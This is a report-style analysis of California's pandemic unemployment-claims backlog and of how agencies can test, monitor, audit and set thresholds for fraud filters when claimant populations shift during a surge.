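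By September 2020, about 1.6 million claims were more than three weeks late. *Overseeing Improvements at EDD During COVID 19* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2020) divides these into about 600,000 applications that the department had not processed and about 1 million existing claims with interrupted payments. A planner who counts only new applications would miss the larger group. People already on benefits have to certify their eligibility every two weeks, and answers that conflict with their files can create more work for staff. As a surge adds people to the rolls, this work can keep growing after new applications have peaked.

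### Work that the backlog creates

The backlog rule treats new claims and staff capacity as independent of the backlog, but in California the backlog increased new claims and reduced staff capacity.

People who heard nothing often applied again. Between 28 April and 1 August 2020, 272,103 people filed more than one claim, which produced at least 350,000 surplus claims by the strike team's figures. Some of the heaviest repeat filers may have been fraudsters (one person filed 131 claims), but the team thought that most people were confused. Staff had to merge the duplicates by hand before they could decide the claim. Each brief manual identity check also led to at least three longer tasks for the unit that recalculates benefits.

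The telephones had the same problem. The department answered about 0.5% of calls from mid-March to the end of April, according to the California State Auditor. The Legislative Analyst's Office describes this as fewer than 1% of callers, but the auditor counted calls. By the end of April the average caller was trying at least ten times, so the share of people who got through in a given week may have been nearer 5%. The department increased its call centre staff from 1,270 in January to about 5,640 in October, but many of the new agents could not change a claim. Richardson and Pahlka calculated that at most 1.4% of the calls answered in one week of August solved the caller's problem, and almost all of those were password resets.

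Hiring also took experienced staff away from claims, because the department used them to teach new recruits in groups of 180. Recruits needed about six months to learn the work, which had an 800-page training manual. An experienced processor could complete 24 claims a day, so keeping up with August's referrals would have taken about 1,000 of them working on nothing else. The recalculation unit grew from 42 people in January to 557 in August. The strike team found no work that the new employees were qualified to do, while recalculations were taking two to five times as long as before. It concluded that the new employees had reduced the department's overall capacity to below its pre-pandemic level. The department had managed to hire hundreds of call agents but not the 40 people it needed to open and scan mail.

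### How deadlines turned the backlog into refusals

A claim also leaves the backlog when the agency refuses it. California claimants whose identity was in question had ten days to send documents, and until September 2020 they had to use the post. The department had no matching deadline for opening its mail. If an agency takes three weeks to open a letter but closes the file after ten days, a claimant who replied on the first day will look the same as one who never replied.

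Other claimants failed for similarly ordinary reasons. The strike team found that 56,256 people had sent identity documents that were not on the approved list, and the department disqualified 11,404 of them for it. Thousands of addresses were too long for the database, so letters to them would have come back as undeliverable. Employees nevertheless told the team that the tens of thousands of people who had not replied were fraudsters. Michigan's MiDAS system had similarly treated a failure to reply as a sign of fraud.

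Missed deadlines of this kind accounted for almost all of California's 3.4 million disqualifications. The strike team had warned that the department might come to favor any ground for disqualification because it removed a claim from the backlog. There is no evidence that managers deliberately used missed deadlines to clear the queue, but legislators could not have noticed if they had from the weekly figures they received. By the end of June 2021 the department had reported only 705,000 denials and disqualifications, because it interpreted the legal phrase "found ineligible" to exclude people it refused on procedural grounds. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggests that the department could have extended the deadline, or paid claimants provisionally while their documents waited.

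If the 78% success rate on appeal held for all these refusals, about 2.65 million would have been wrong. But only about 6% of the disqualified claimants appealed, and they were not a random sample. They had received the notice, understood it, and thought a hearing worth the trouble. Someone using a stolen identity has good reason to avoid a hearing, and someone with a second, valid claim may have had no need to appeal. Both would make the success rate higher among people who appealed than it would have been among those who did not. But some eligible people did not appeal because they never received the notice, could not read it in English, or gave up.

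The successful appeals amount to just under 5% of all refusals. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *LAO Report Overview* (2022) estimates that improper denials of all kinds affected as many as 1 million workers during the pandemic. To find the actual error rate, the department would have to reopen a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

The strike team made this mistake itself. From May to July 2020, reviewers judged that 804 of 183,167 people in the identity database were impostors. Because judges had overturned 53% of the department's decisions in identity appeals, the team inferred that about half of the 804 were genuine. It also printed the share of impostors as .04% instead of 0.44%. Neither error undermines its main point that manual identity checks took up most of the referral capacity and identified few impostors. The number of thieves who failed to reply is unknown,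 so the checks may have stopped more fraud than the 804 cases suggest.

### Two weeks without new claims

The strike team advised the department to automate identity checks, return experienced staff to claims, and move new recruits to opening mail and sorting claims. It also recommended measuring every step of the process daily and hiding the "new claim" button from anyone who already had a claim from the past year.

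The department resisted a proposal to switch off minor flags, such as a missing middle name, until the new identity check was ready. It argued against weakening its defences when the volume of claims suggested more fraud. The concern was reasonable, since PUA claims jumped to almost 120,000 a day at the end of August and the state called in cybersecurity specialists. But these flags did little to stop thieves who copied official records exactly, and a rise in fraud would not make them more useful. The team believed that switching them off would have kept hundreds of thousands of claims away from staff during the August spikes.

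The most drastic recommendation was to stop accepting new claims for two weeks, which the department did that autumn. In the worked example, the agency has a backlog of 150,000, receives 100,000 claims a week and refers 40% of them to staff. During a two-week pause, staff clear 50,000 claims and the backlog falls to 100,000. When the agency reopens, 200,000 people file the claims they had postponed, and 80,000 of those go to staff. The backlog is then 180,000, the same as it would have been without the pause. If the agency has used the two weeks to cut its referral share to 20%, only 40,000 of the postponed claims go to staff and the backlog is 140,000. It then falls by 5,000 a week. A pause is therefore useful mainly as time to lower the referral share. California used its pause to introduce automated identity checks.

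The backlog fell from a peak of 1.8 million to about 500,000 by mid-November, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, but was back above 800,000 by 13 January 2021. The fall cannot be attributed to the pause alone, because the department changed its identity checks and staffing at about the same time. The later rise is also hard to interpret. When the State Auditor had the department examine the 685,700 claims in the backlog it reported in mid-December, the department found that fewer than 20,000 were unpaid because staff still had work to do on them. About half of the 685,700 were waiting for claimants to certify their eligibility, and most of the rest needed work that was not holding up a payment.

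The published backlog also omitted a lot of postponed work. In March 2020 the department's director, Sharon Hilliard, had warned that keeping all the eligibility checks would create a backlog lasting "months if not well into next year", according to messages obtained by CalMatters, a news site. The department postponed most of those checks, and by December it had 12.7 million unresolved eligibility questions. It estimated that each would take 30 minutes, so resolving half of them would take more than 3 million hours. Postponing a check lowers the referral share immediately, but the agency should still count the check as work it has to do.

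### Numbers for a plan

A planner can estimate most of the quantities in the backlog rule before a surge. The table gives California's experience as a guide.

| Quantity | How to estimate it | California in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Referral share | Log every reason for referral, not just the first | 40% in August, mostly for identity |
| Tasks per referred claim | Follow a sample of claims to the end | At least four for a manual identity check |
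| Staff capacity | Use actual output, minus time spent training others | At most 2,400 claims a day |
| Time to add capacity | Time from hiring to independent work | About six months |
| Repeat claims | Count people as well as claims | 272,103 people filed more than once in about three months |
| Time to open mail | Compare it with the claimant's deadline | Not measured, against a ten-day deadline |

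The number of claims at the peak is harder to estimate, and recent data can be misleading. In October 2020 the department was using the previous week's new claims to project its workload for each of the next three months. New claims were falling, so the projection fell too. But in the previous five years claims had risen by an average of 25% between October and January, and the department's own forecasters expected a 21% rise. Managers did not use that forecast, partly because it had been too high for October. The California State Auditor advised the department to model several scenarios, staff for the likely ones and keep a contingency plan for the rest.

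Agencies can plan staffing around two scenarios, an ordinary recession and a sudden shutdown. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overview of Efforts to Modernize EDD's Benefit Systems* (2026), about 1 million Californians claim unemployment benefits in a year of low unemployment, and about 2 million did in past downturns. In the three recessions before the pandemic, new claims rose for at least six months before they peaked. Training a recruit takes about that long, so an agency that starts hiring at the first signs of a recession could have new staff ready around the peak. In April 2020, by contrast, California received about 13 times as many claims as in April 2019, only weeks after the shutdown began. An insurer or disaster agency should plan for a similarly abrupt start, because claims from a hurricane do not build up over six months.

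The agency in the worked example could plan to use 80% of its capacity, or 20,000 reviews a week, to keep waits short. If an ordinary recession doubled its claims to 80,000 a week, it could refer up to 25% of them to staff. It could get down to that share in quiet years by removing checks that rarely find anything. If claims rose thirteenfold to 520,000 a week, it could refer less than 4%, which would probably mean giving up checks that are worth keeping in normal times. For that scenario it needs a simpler fallback mode, prepared in advance.

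California law has required the Employment Development Department to have a recession plan since 2021. The statute, reproduced in the department's *Recession Plan* (2024), requires it to name the indicators it will watch, its backup for a sudden influx of work, and the procedures it would change if claims rose far enough. The department says it has hired 1,131 more claims staff since 2022 and cleared the work it postponed in the pandemic. The Legislative Analyst's Office considers the department better placed than in 2008, but warned in February 2026 that nobody had stress tested the functions added since the pandemic.

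The number of new claims each week is a better trigger for switching to a fallback mode than the size of the backlog. In the worked example, referrals exceed staff capacity once new claims pass 62,500 a week. Staff would be three weeks behind once 75,000 claims were waiting, and in the thirteenfold surge, with 40% of claims still going to staff, the backlog would pass that level within the first week.

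## Testing and monitoring a model as the claimants change

A staffing plan depends on the agency's estimate of the share of claims its software will send to staff. The agency can measure that share, and the accuracy of its fraud filter, only on claims it has already received. Both can change within days when a surge brings different claimants. The agency can use simple arithmetic to correct its old measurements for some kinds of change. For the rest, it has to test the system on simulated emergencies beforehand and keep investigating a few randomly chosen claims during the surge.

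### The probabilities behind a fraud filter

Let X be the features of a claim, such as the number of employers and the wages on record. Let Y be 1 if the claim is fraudulent and 0 if it is honest. P(X) is the mix of claims the agency receives, P(Y) is the share that are fraudulent, and P(Y|X) is the probability that a claim with given features is fraudulent. A fraud model estimates P(Y|X) from past claims, and the filter flags a claim if the estimate is high enough.

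In these terms, covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Label shift changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y), the mix of features among fraudulent and among honest claims. Concept drift changes P(Y|X). Label shift also changes P(Y|X), because a suspicious claim is more likely to be fraudulent when fraud is more common, but the agency can calculate that change.

These three cases are idealised. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) note in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* that almost every real shift mixes all three in unknown proportions.

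### Reweighting old claims

If only the mix of claims has changed, an agency can estimate how its filter will perform by giving more weight to old claims of the kinds that have become common. The weight for a claim with features x is:

w(x) = new share of claims like x ÷ old share of claims like x

Suppose an agency tested its filter on 10,000 past claims, of which 90% listed one employer and 10% listed several. In the surge, 40% of claims list several.

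| Employers | Past claims | Wrongly flagged | Share in the surge | Weight | Weighted wrong flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 9,000 | 180 | 60% | 0.67 | 120 |
| Several | 1,000 | 120 | 40% | 4 | 480 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 100% | | 600 |

The filter wrongly flagged 3% of past claims, but the agency should expect it to wrongly flag 6% in the surge. At 100,000 claims a week, that means 6,000 people wrongly flagged each week instead of 3,000. The agency can work this out in the first week because it needs to know what the new claims look like but not which are fraudulent.

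The estimate is less precise than a sample of 10,000 claims would suggest, because 1,000 old claims now represent 40% of the caseload. The standard formula for effective sample size, (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights), gives 5,000. When claims have dozens of features, analysts usually train a second model to tell old claims from new ones and derive the weights from its predictions, which adds further error.

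Reweighting relies on two assumptions, and a disaster can break both. The first is that P(Y|X) has not changed. It did change in 2020, because Congress made many people without recent wages eligible. The second is that every kind of new claim appears in the old data in reasonable numbers. Suppose the old 10,000 claims include only ten from self-employed people, who make up 40% of the surge. Each of the ten gets a weight of 400, so one mistake among them moves the estimated error rate by four percentage points. If the old data include none, as was nearly true of state unemployment records before PUA, the formula divides by zero.

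### Correcting for more fraud

If only the amount of fraud has changed, an agency can estimate the new amount from the share of claims its filter flags. The filter in the first section's example had these error rates:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent claims | 80% | 20% |
| Honest claims | 5% | 95% |

If a share *s* of claims is fraudulent, the filter flags a share *f* = 0.80*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*). Rearranging gives:

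*s* = (*f* − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05)

In normal times the filter flags 7.25% of claims, from which the formula correctly estimates that 3% of claims are fraudulent. If the filter begins to flag 14%, the formula's estimate rises to 12%. Precision would then be 0.80 × 12 ÷ 14, or about 69%, compared with 33% before.

The agency can also correct each claim's estimated probability of fraud. The overall odds of fraud were 3 to 97 and are now 12 to 88, about 4.4 times as high, so the agency multiplies each claim's odds by 4.4. A 20% probability from the old model becomes about 52%.

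This method assumes that the filter still catches 80% of fraud and flags 5% of honest claims. Suppose instead that fraud has stayed at 3%, but the new honest claimants have irregular work histories and the filter flags 12% of them. It again flags about 14% of all claims, so the agency sees the same number on its dashboard. But only about 17% of the people whose claims it is holding are fraudsters, compared with about two-thirds if the assumptions held. The method can also miss a rise in fraud. If thieves with complete stolen identities pass the filter as easily as honest claimants do, the flagged share will not rise however many of them there are.

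Concept drift has no such correction, so the agency has to investigate new claims to find out what their features now indicate.

### Test data that the filter chose

All these calculations start from claims whose outcome the agency knows. It usually learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if somebody investigated, and investigators mostly look at claims that the filter flagged. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) defines it formally as an outcome Y that is 0 or 1 if an earlier decision D equals 1, and missing otherwise. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, in which doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients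 who already look ill and so misjudge how well a cheaper test works.

In the first section's example, the filter caught 240 frauds and missed 60. If investigators examine only the 725 claims it flagged, the 60 stay in the records as honest claims, and the filter appears to have caught all the fraud. If a new gang then files 300 more fraudulent claims that the filter does not flag, the filter's true catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, but the rate calculated from the records stays at 100%.

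Retraining on these records makes the problem worse because the new model learns to treat the gang's claims as honest. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy measured only on observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most. Its example is bail, where nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

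Banks have the reverse problem. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, point out that a bank can learn whether an applicant was a fraudster only if it opened the account. A benefits agency can lack fraud labels for both paid and refused claims, because it rarely investigates the claims it pays and may refuse a claim over missing documents without finding out who filed it. Some of its labels may also be wrong. For example, a model trained on the fraud findings of Michigan's MiDAS system would have learned largely to predict which claimants don't answer questionnaires.

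In a surge, agencies move investigators to processing claims, and new labels can stop arriving just as P(Y|X) is changing. In 2020, California's postponed eligibility checks and the gap in the federal audit both cut off new labels.

### Models in use during the pandemic

Some of the clearest measurements of a sudden shift come from airlines and hospitals. In *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19*, Garg, Shukla and colleagues (2021) studied a model that an international airline used to predict whether a customer would buy an optional extra. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen non-buyer, was 75% in training but fell to 50% in use, no better than chance. The developers had tested the model thoroughly by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data, but that data ended in December 2019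 and so included no customer behavior during lockdowns.

Hospital models also got worse. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, trained 269 models on 102,666 operations at a German hospital to predict which patients would die there after surgery. They compared results for January to March 2020 with those for April and May. The average AUC fell only from 0.92 to 0.87, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across levels of recall, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. About 1% of patients died in each period, so a change in the death rate cannot explain the fall. However, the second period had only about 22 deaths, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

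Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried three precautions that a developer could have taken before the pandemic: giving less weight to older cases, training only on the latest six months of data, and rescaling the numerical inputs. None prevented the decline.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. They compared the three weeks before each health system's first Covid patient with the three weeks after. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the number of alerts rose by 43%, although there were 35% fewer patients. They did not measure accuracy, so they could not tell how much of the rise was false alarms and how much came from hospitals cancelling routine surgery and keeping only sicker patients. Similarly,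 a fraud team whose filter flags twice as many claims cannot tell from the count alone whether the filter is making more mistakes or the mix of claims has changed. Even correct alerts can overwhelm staff, and the University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts within a month of its first Covid patient after nurses complained.

The largest study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), covers 27.8 million yearly observations of US veterans. It examined a model that identifies patients at high risk of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. Between 2016 and 2020 the model's precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, adding about 18,288 false positives, while its overall accuracy and AUC stayed stable. Most of this fall looks like label shift, because the share of veterans with one of these outcomes dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%.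 At the model's original error rates, that drop alone would have cut precision to about 15%. Removing the inputs that had changed most did not help.

Not every model failed. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (Epifano, Glass and colleagues, 2023) reports that its model still performed well when 80% of patients in a 2021 group died, compared with 8% in its training data. But the study had outcomes for only 21 patients in that group and 22 in a later one. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports no decline in a blood-test model over a year of monitoring, although the model's training data included no Covid patients. The monitoring began in October 2021, well after the pandemic's first shock.

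None of these models decided benefit claims. A similar decline in a fraud filter's performance could go unnoticed for much longer, because hospitals find out which patients died, but an agency may never learn which of the claims it paid were fraudulent.

### Whether robust training helps

Robust training aims to improve a model's performance on the group of cases it handles worst, or on the worst plausible mix of groups, rather than its average performance. The evidence that it helps with tabular data, such as claims records, is mixed.

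Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks, testing each model on a kind of person or institution absent from its training data. A well-tuned standard model lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy when predicting unemployment for people with an unfamiliar level of education. It lost 14.5 points when predicting public health insurance coverage for people with an unfamiliar disability status, and 34.5 when predicting pupils' answers at unfamiliar schools. The researchers chose tasks on which standard models were known to lose accuracy, so these losses may be larger than usual.

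No method removed the losses in accuracy. The robust methods narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases mainly by doing worse on the familiar ones, and none consistently beat standard decision-tree models such as XGBoost. Methods designed for label shift often lowered accuracy on both kinds of case. Models that were more accurate on familiar cases also tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar ones, so improving an ordinary model is still worthwhile.

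The size of the loss correlated with the size of the change in P(Y), at about 0.7, but not clearly with changes in P(X) or P(Y|X). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), who built the WhyShift benchmark, found in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that concept drift, a change in P(Y|X), was the most common kind of shift in the five tabular datasets they examined. The two teams used different data and measures, so neither result shows which kind of shift will dominate in a claims surge.

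The Bank Account Fraud datasets that Jesus and colleagues released are closer to the data a benefits filter handles. Each of the six datasets contains a million synthetic applications, modelled on real ones that a large bank received over eight months. Between 0.85% and 1.5% of the applications are fraudulent, depending on the month. A model that flagged nothing would be about 99% accurate on such data, so the researchers measured how much fraud each model caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of honest applicants. If 1% of applications were fraudulent, even a model that caught all the fraud at that setting would flag so many honest applicants that only about 17% of the flagged applications would be fraudulent.

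Researchers trained 100 fraud-detection models on the first six months of each of several datasets and tested them on the last two months. In one dataset, some features that help to identify fraud stop being useful after the sixth month, to imitate fraudsters learning to avoid the filter. The models caught much less fraud on this dataset than on a similar one without the late change. The models that did best on the basic dataset were not always best on this one, so an agency that picks a model using data from a calm period may pick the wrong one. On the basic dataset, the best models were also more than three times as likely to flag honest applicants over 50 as younger ones. If a surge brought in many older claimants, false positives would rise even without concept drift.

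Researchers have since turned to tabular foundation models, which learn from very large collections of tables and can then make predictions on a new table from labelled examples. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks. AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the type of shift, although a few models improved slightly on some of the new data. The largest losses came on a task that separated children by household poverty, the kind of difference a benefits agency should expect in a recession.

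The best recent result for robust training is in Kim, Jo and Chae's *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026). They adjusted 0.016% of the parameters in TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, so that it gave more weight to examples from small groups. Over five datasets, its average accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, and its average across groups rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. The gains were smaller when a model trained on one US state predicted incomes in another, with the worst group's accuracy rising from 64.2% to 68.3%. Within Massachusetts, the worst group's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%.

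The groups combined a personal attribute with an outcome, for example young people who defaulted on a loan, so some of the gain may come from predicting the rarer outcome more often. A fraud filter that did this would flag more claims. The method also handles only changes in the proportions of groups already in the training data. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) explains that reweighting a training sample cannot supply information about kinds of cases the sample never covers. An agency could use reweighting to prepare for more part-time workers, but it would not have helped with the first self-employed claimants in a system built for employees.

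Other recent methods have similar limits. *Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (Ying, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports more robust predictions from a method that rescales the new data to match the old, but an agency cannot do this until the new claims arrive. *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (Abelenda and Chushig-Muzo, 2026) also reports improvements from combining predictions for several altered copies of each case, but on only two datasets.

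### A stress test in five steps

An agency can find many weaknesses by running its whole system, including staff, through a simulated emergency. Suppose its filter has the error rates given earlier and staff can check 5,000 flagged claims a week.

The agency first replays the claims from a past peak in their original order, giving the software only the information that was available on each date. If the agency uses records that staff corrected later, the system will look better than it was. An agency with no records of its own peak can use another agency's pattern, such as California's thirteenfold rise.

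Next, the agency adds claims from the groups that are likely to grow. It can copy past claims from part-time workers or people with several jobs. Copying is not enough for groups with very few past claims, because ten real claims repeated 400 times still contain only ten work histories. For these groups, staff who know the programme should write varied examples, including difficult ones such as a hairdresser who has moved twice and keeps her accounts on paper.

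In the third step, the agency removes a data source. Employers may stop replying, or a flood may close the office that supplies property records. The test should cover both a source that returns nothing and one that returns old data without warning.

The agency then adds simulated claims from fraudsters who use accurate stolen records. It can create fictitious people whose names, birth dates and wages match the official databases, and change only the bank account and contact details. Some of these claims should share an address and others should not, because gangs that have learned from earlier prosecutions will spread their claims across different addresses.

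The table shows what might happen at a peak of 100,000 ordinary claims a week, with each change added to the ones before. It assumes that the filter flags 5% of honest claims at first, 10% after the second step and 15% after the third, and that it flags claims made with stolen identities at the same rates.

| Change added | Claims flagged a week | Precision | Share of fraud caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
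| Peak volume | 7,250 | 33% | 80% |
| More people with irregular work | 12,100 | 20% | 80% |
| Wage records unavailable | 16,950 | 14% | 80% |
| 5,000 claims with accurate stolen records | 17,700 | 18% | 39% |

Precision improves in the last row even though the filter now misses most of the fraud. A manager who watched only precision would think the filter was getting better.

The fifth step is to limit staff to the number who would be available, allowing for illness, training duties and closed offices. Examiners should also work through a sample of the claims, because a simulation will not show that a screen takes two minutes to load or that a letter makes no sense. In the example, staff fall behind by 12,700 claims a week. After four weeks the agency is holding about 51,000 claims, about 42,000 of them honest, and a newly flagged claimant will wait about ten weeks.

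The agency should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. The right limits depend on the law and on what delay does to claimants, but it might use the following:

| Measure | Possible failing result |
|---|---|
| Wait for a held claim | More than three weeks at any point |
| Honest claims flagged | More than 10% overall, or twice the average in any large group |
| Fraud caught, by number and by value | Less than half |
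| Loss of one data source | The system refuses or accuses people because a record is missing |
| Mail and telephone work | Staff open replies after the claimant's deadline |

The example fails on the first three. Retraining the model might solve part of the problem, but the agency may do better to change the filter's threshold, drop a check, or prepare a fallback mode. Passing shows only that the system can handle the emergencies people anticipated.

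### Watching a live model

Once a surge begins, an agency can see within hours whether the incoming claims look different. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the shares of claims in each category before and now:

PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

In the earlier example, claims from people with several employers rose from 10% to 40%. This group contributes 0.42 to the PSI and the remaining claims contribute 0.12, for a total of 0.54. As a rule of thumb, analysts treat a value below 0.1 as a minor change and one above 0.25 as a large one. If a category was empty in the old data, the index is infinite, so the agency should report new kinds of claimant separately.

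Agencies can use two-sample tests to check whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. The chi-square test compares categories, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as those of last year's wages and this week's. In the German study, Kagerbauer and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and found significant changes in many inputs, including all the important ones that their best models shared. But with large samples, almost any difference is statistically significant. If an agency compares two sets of 100,000 claims, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points is statistically significant, so the agency should consider the size of a change as well as the test result.

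Neither method can detect concept drift by itself, because both use only X. Suppose 10% of claims lack recent wages both before and after a change in the law, but the share of those claims that are fraudulent falls from 20% to 2%. The PSI is zero and every two-sample test shows no change, while the filter keeps flagging these claimants, almost all of whom are now honest. The model's scores will not look unusual either, because it still gives the same scores to the same kinds of claim.

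A test for changes in the input data can also raise an alarm when a model's predictions have not got worse. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, a test correctly detected the arrival of Covid in hospital images, but the model's AUC stayed about the same.

Garg and colleagues tried to detect both kinds of change in the airline data. One method searched for unusual groups of customers and needed no data from after the shock, but it could detect only changes in P(X). The other could detect changes in P(Y|X), but it had to be trained on data from customers who had already bought or declined during the pandemic. The researchers used six months of this data to assess the seventh month.

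An agency should investigate claims when a population stability index (PSI) or two-sample test raises an alarm, but should not assume the model is still accurate when neither does. If the investigations show small, frequent changes, Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration, which adjusts the model's probabilities without rebuilding it. They recommend retraining for large, lasting changes. Both methods need recent claims with known outcomes.

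### The random audit sample

An agency can get those outcomes by investigating a random sample of claims, whatever the filter decided. The sample should include paid, held and refused claims. Investigators should not see the filter's score, and they should record a claimant who does not reply as unresolved, not as fraudulent. The agency does not need to delay payment until the audit is finished.

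The sample size follows from a standard formula. For a margin of error *e* at 95% confidence, an agency needs:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the share to be estimated. The required sample is largest when p is 50%, and with a margin of error of three percentage points it is 1,067, or about 1,070 cases. The total number of claims hardly affects this figure, so 1,070 cases are enough for a state with 100,000 claims or one with several million.

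The margin is narrower for a rare event. If 3% of claims are fraudulent, a sample of 1,070 will contain about 32 frauds, and the agency can estimate the fraud share to within about one point. But its estimate of the share of fraud the filter catches is based on only those 32 cases, so the margin is about 14 points. An agency that wants a margin of three points for each of four groups of claimants needs about 1,070 cases from each, or 4,280 in all.

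Sampling flagged and unflagged claims separately can save work. In the example of 10,000 claims, investigators have already checked the 725 that the filter flagged and found 240 frauds. Suppose they also check 500 of the other 9,275 at random and find three. That suggests about 56 missed frauds and a catch rate of about 81%. With so few cases, the number missed could plausibly be from 11 to 162, which puts the catch rate between about 60% and 95%. Before the audit, the catch rate could have been almost anything. *Hidden Tails* (2026) develops this idea into a method for deciding where to collect more outcomes, which ranks groups by how much each check would reduce the uncertainty relative to its cost.

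A much smaller sample can reveal a large change early. The Inspector General's auditors judged 22 of 98 PUA claims likely to be fraudulent. If those claims are treated as a simple random sample, the margin of error on that 22% is roughly eight percentage points. That is too wide for budgeting, but easily narrow enough to distinguish the new programme from one with 3% fraud. An agency that audited 100 new claims a week from the start would have comparable evidence once investigators finished the first batch, and would pass 1,070 cases in the eleventh week.

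Audits take little staff time compared with the rest of the work. The agency in the previous section could review 25,000 claims a week, so 100 audits would take 0.4% of a week's capacity if each took as long as an ordinary review. A proper investigation might take ten times as long, which would raise the share to 4%. Managers facing a backlog will be tempted to reassign those investigators, so the agency should reserve their time in its surge plan.

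## Setting fraud filters when honest and fraudulent claims rise together

Random audits help an agency estimate how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. The agency still has to decide how likely fraud must be before it stops a payment. It can set this threshold by comparing the harm from holding an honest claim with the harm from paying a fraudulent one. A surge changes both harms, often in opposite directions.

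### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, *H* the cost of wrongly holding an honest claim, and *M* the cost of missing a fraudulent one. If the agency holds the claim, it makes a mistake only if the claimant is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*H*. If it pays, the expected cost is *pM*. It should hold the claim when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to:

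hold if *p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *M*)

If a wrongful hold costs $200 and a missed fraud costs $1,800, the threshold is 200 ÷ (200 + 1,800), or 10%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it is 10% for any agency that considers a missed fraud nine times as bad as a wrongful hold.

The agency normally pays an honest claimant for the missed weeks later, so the harm of a wrongful hold comes from the wait, which can lead to late rent and expensive borrowing, and from benefits that people never collect because they give up. The cost of a missed fraud is the money not yet paid that a hold could save, less anything the agency could recover later. Identity theft also harms the person whose details the thief used. The California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention Have Led to Billions* (2021) explains that victims may receive a tax bill, or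 a demand for repayment, for benefits they never had.

Checking a held claim also takes staff time. If each check costs *r*, the threshold becomes (*H* + *r*) ÷ (*H* + *M*). In the example, a cost of $100 per check would raise the threshold from 10% to 15%.

### How a surge moves the threshold

A 10% threshold might suit an agency that settles most holds within a week, but in 2020 a stolen claim could be worth far more than $1,800. GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* describes a claim that a state rejected about a month after filing because the claimant had not completed an identity check. By then, the state had backdated the claim and paid more than $9,000. If a missed fraud costs $9,000 and a wrongful hold still costs $200, the threshold falls to about 2%, and the agency should hold many more claims.

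But holds also last longer in a surge, and the harm can grow faster than the length of the hold. A claimant who covers one missed week with a credit card may lose her home after ten missed weeks. The table assumes that a ten-week hold costs an honest claimant $6,000.

| Situation | Cost of a wrongful hold | Cost of a missed fraud | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary payments, one-week hold | $200 | $1,800 | 10% |
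| Large backdated payments, one-week hold | $200 | $9,000 | 2% |
| Large backdated payments, ten-week hold | $6,000 | $9,000 | 40% |

An agency that can settle a hold in days can hold claims on much weaker evidence of fraud than one with a ten-week queue. Each additional hold also makes everyone in the queue wait longer. If staff can't keep up, the agency should raise the threshold for holding a claim until they can, or find a faster check.

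Agencies may also set the wrong threshold because missed fraud and wrongly denied claims do not affect them equally. The Legislative Analyst's Office argues that California's ordinary unemployment scheme is tilted towards preventing fraud. Employers' payroll taxes rise when their former workers claim, and the state's Employment Development Department treats employers as its main customers, giving them a 100-page guide to managing unemployment insurance costs. The federal government also presses the department to avoid errors, but does not penalise states that miss its performance targets. Under PUA the incentive may have been the opposite, because the federal government paid for the benefits, so missed fraud did not deplete the state's own fund.

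### The same filter at two levels of fraud

The costs determine the threshold, but the number of honest claims an agency holds also depends on the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent. Suppose a filter catches 90% of fraud and flags 5% of honest claims. If 1% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, it flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent claims and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 90 ÷ 585, or 15%. If 10% are fraudulent, it flags 900 fraudulent claims and 450 honest ones, and its precision is 67%.

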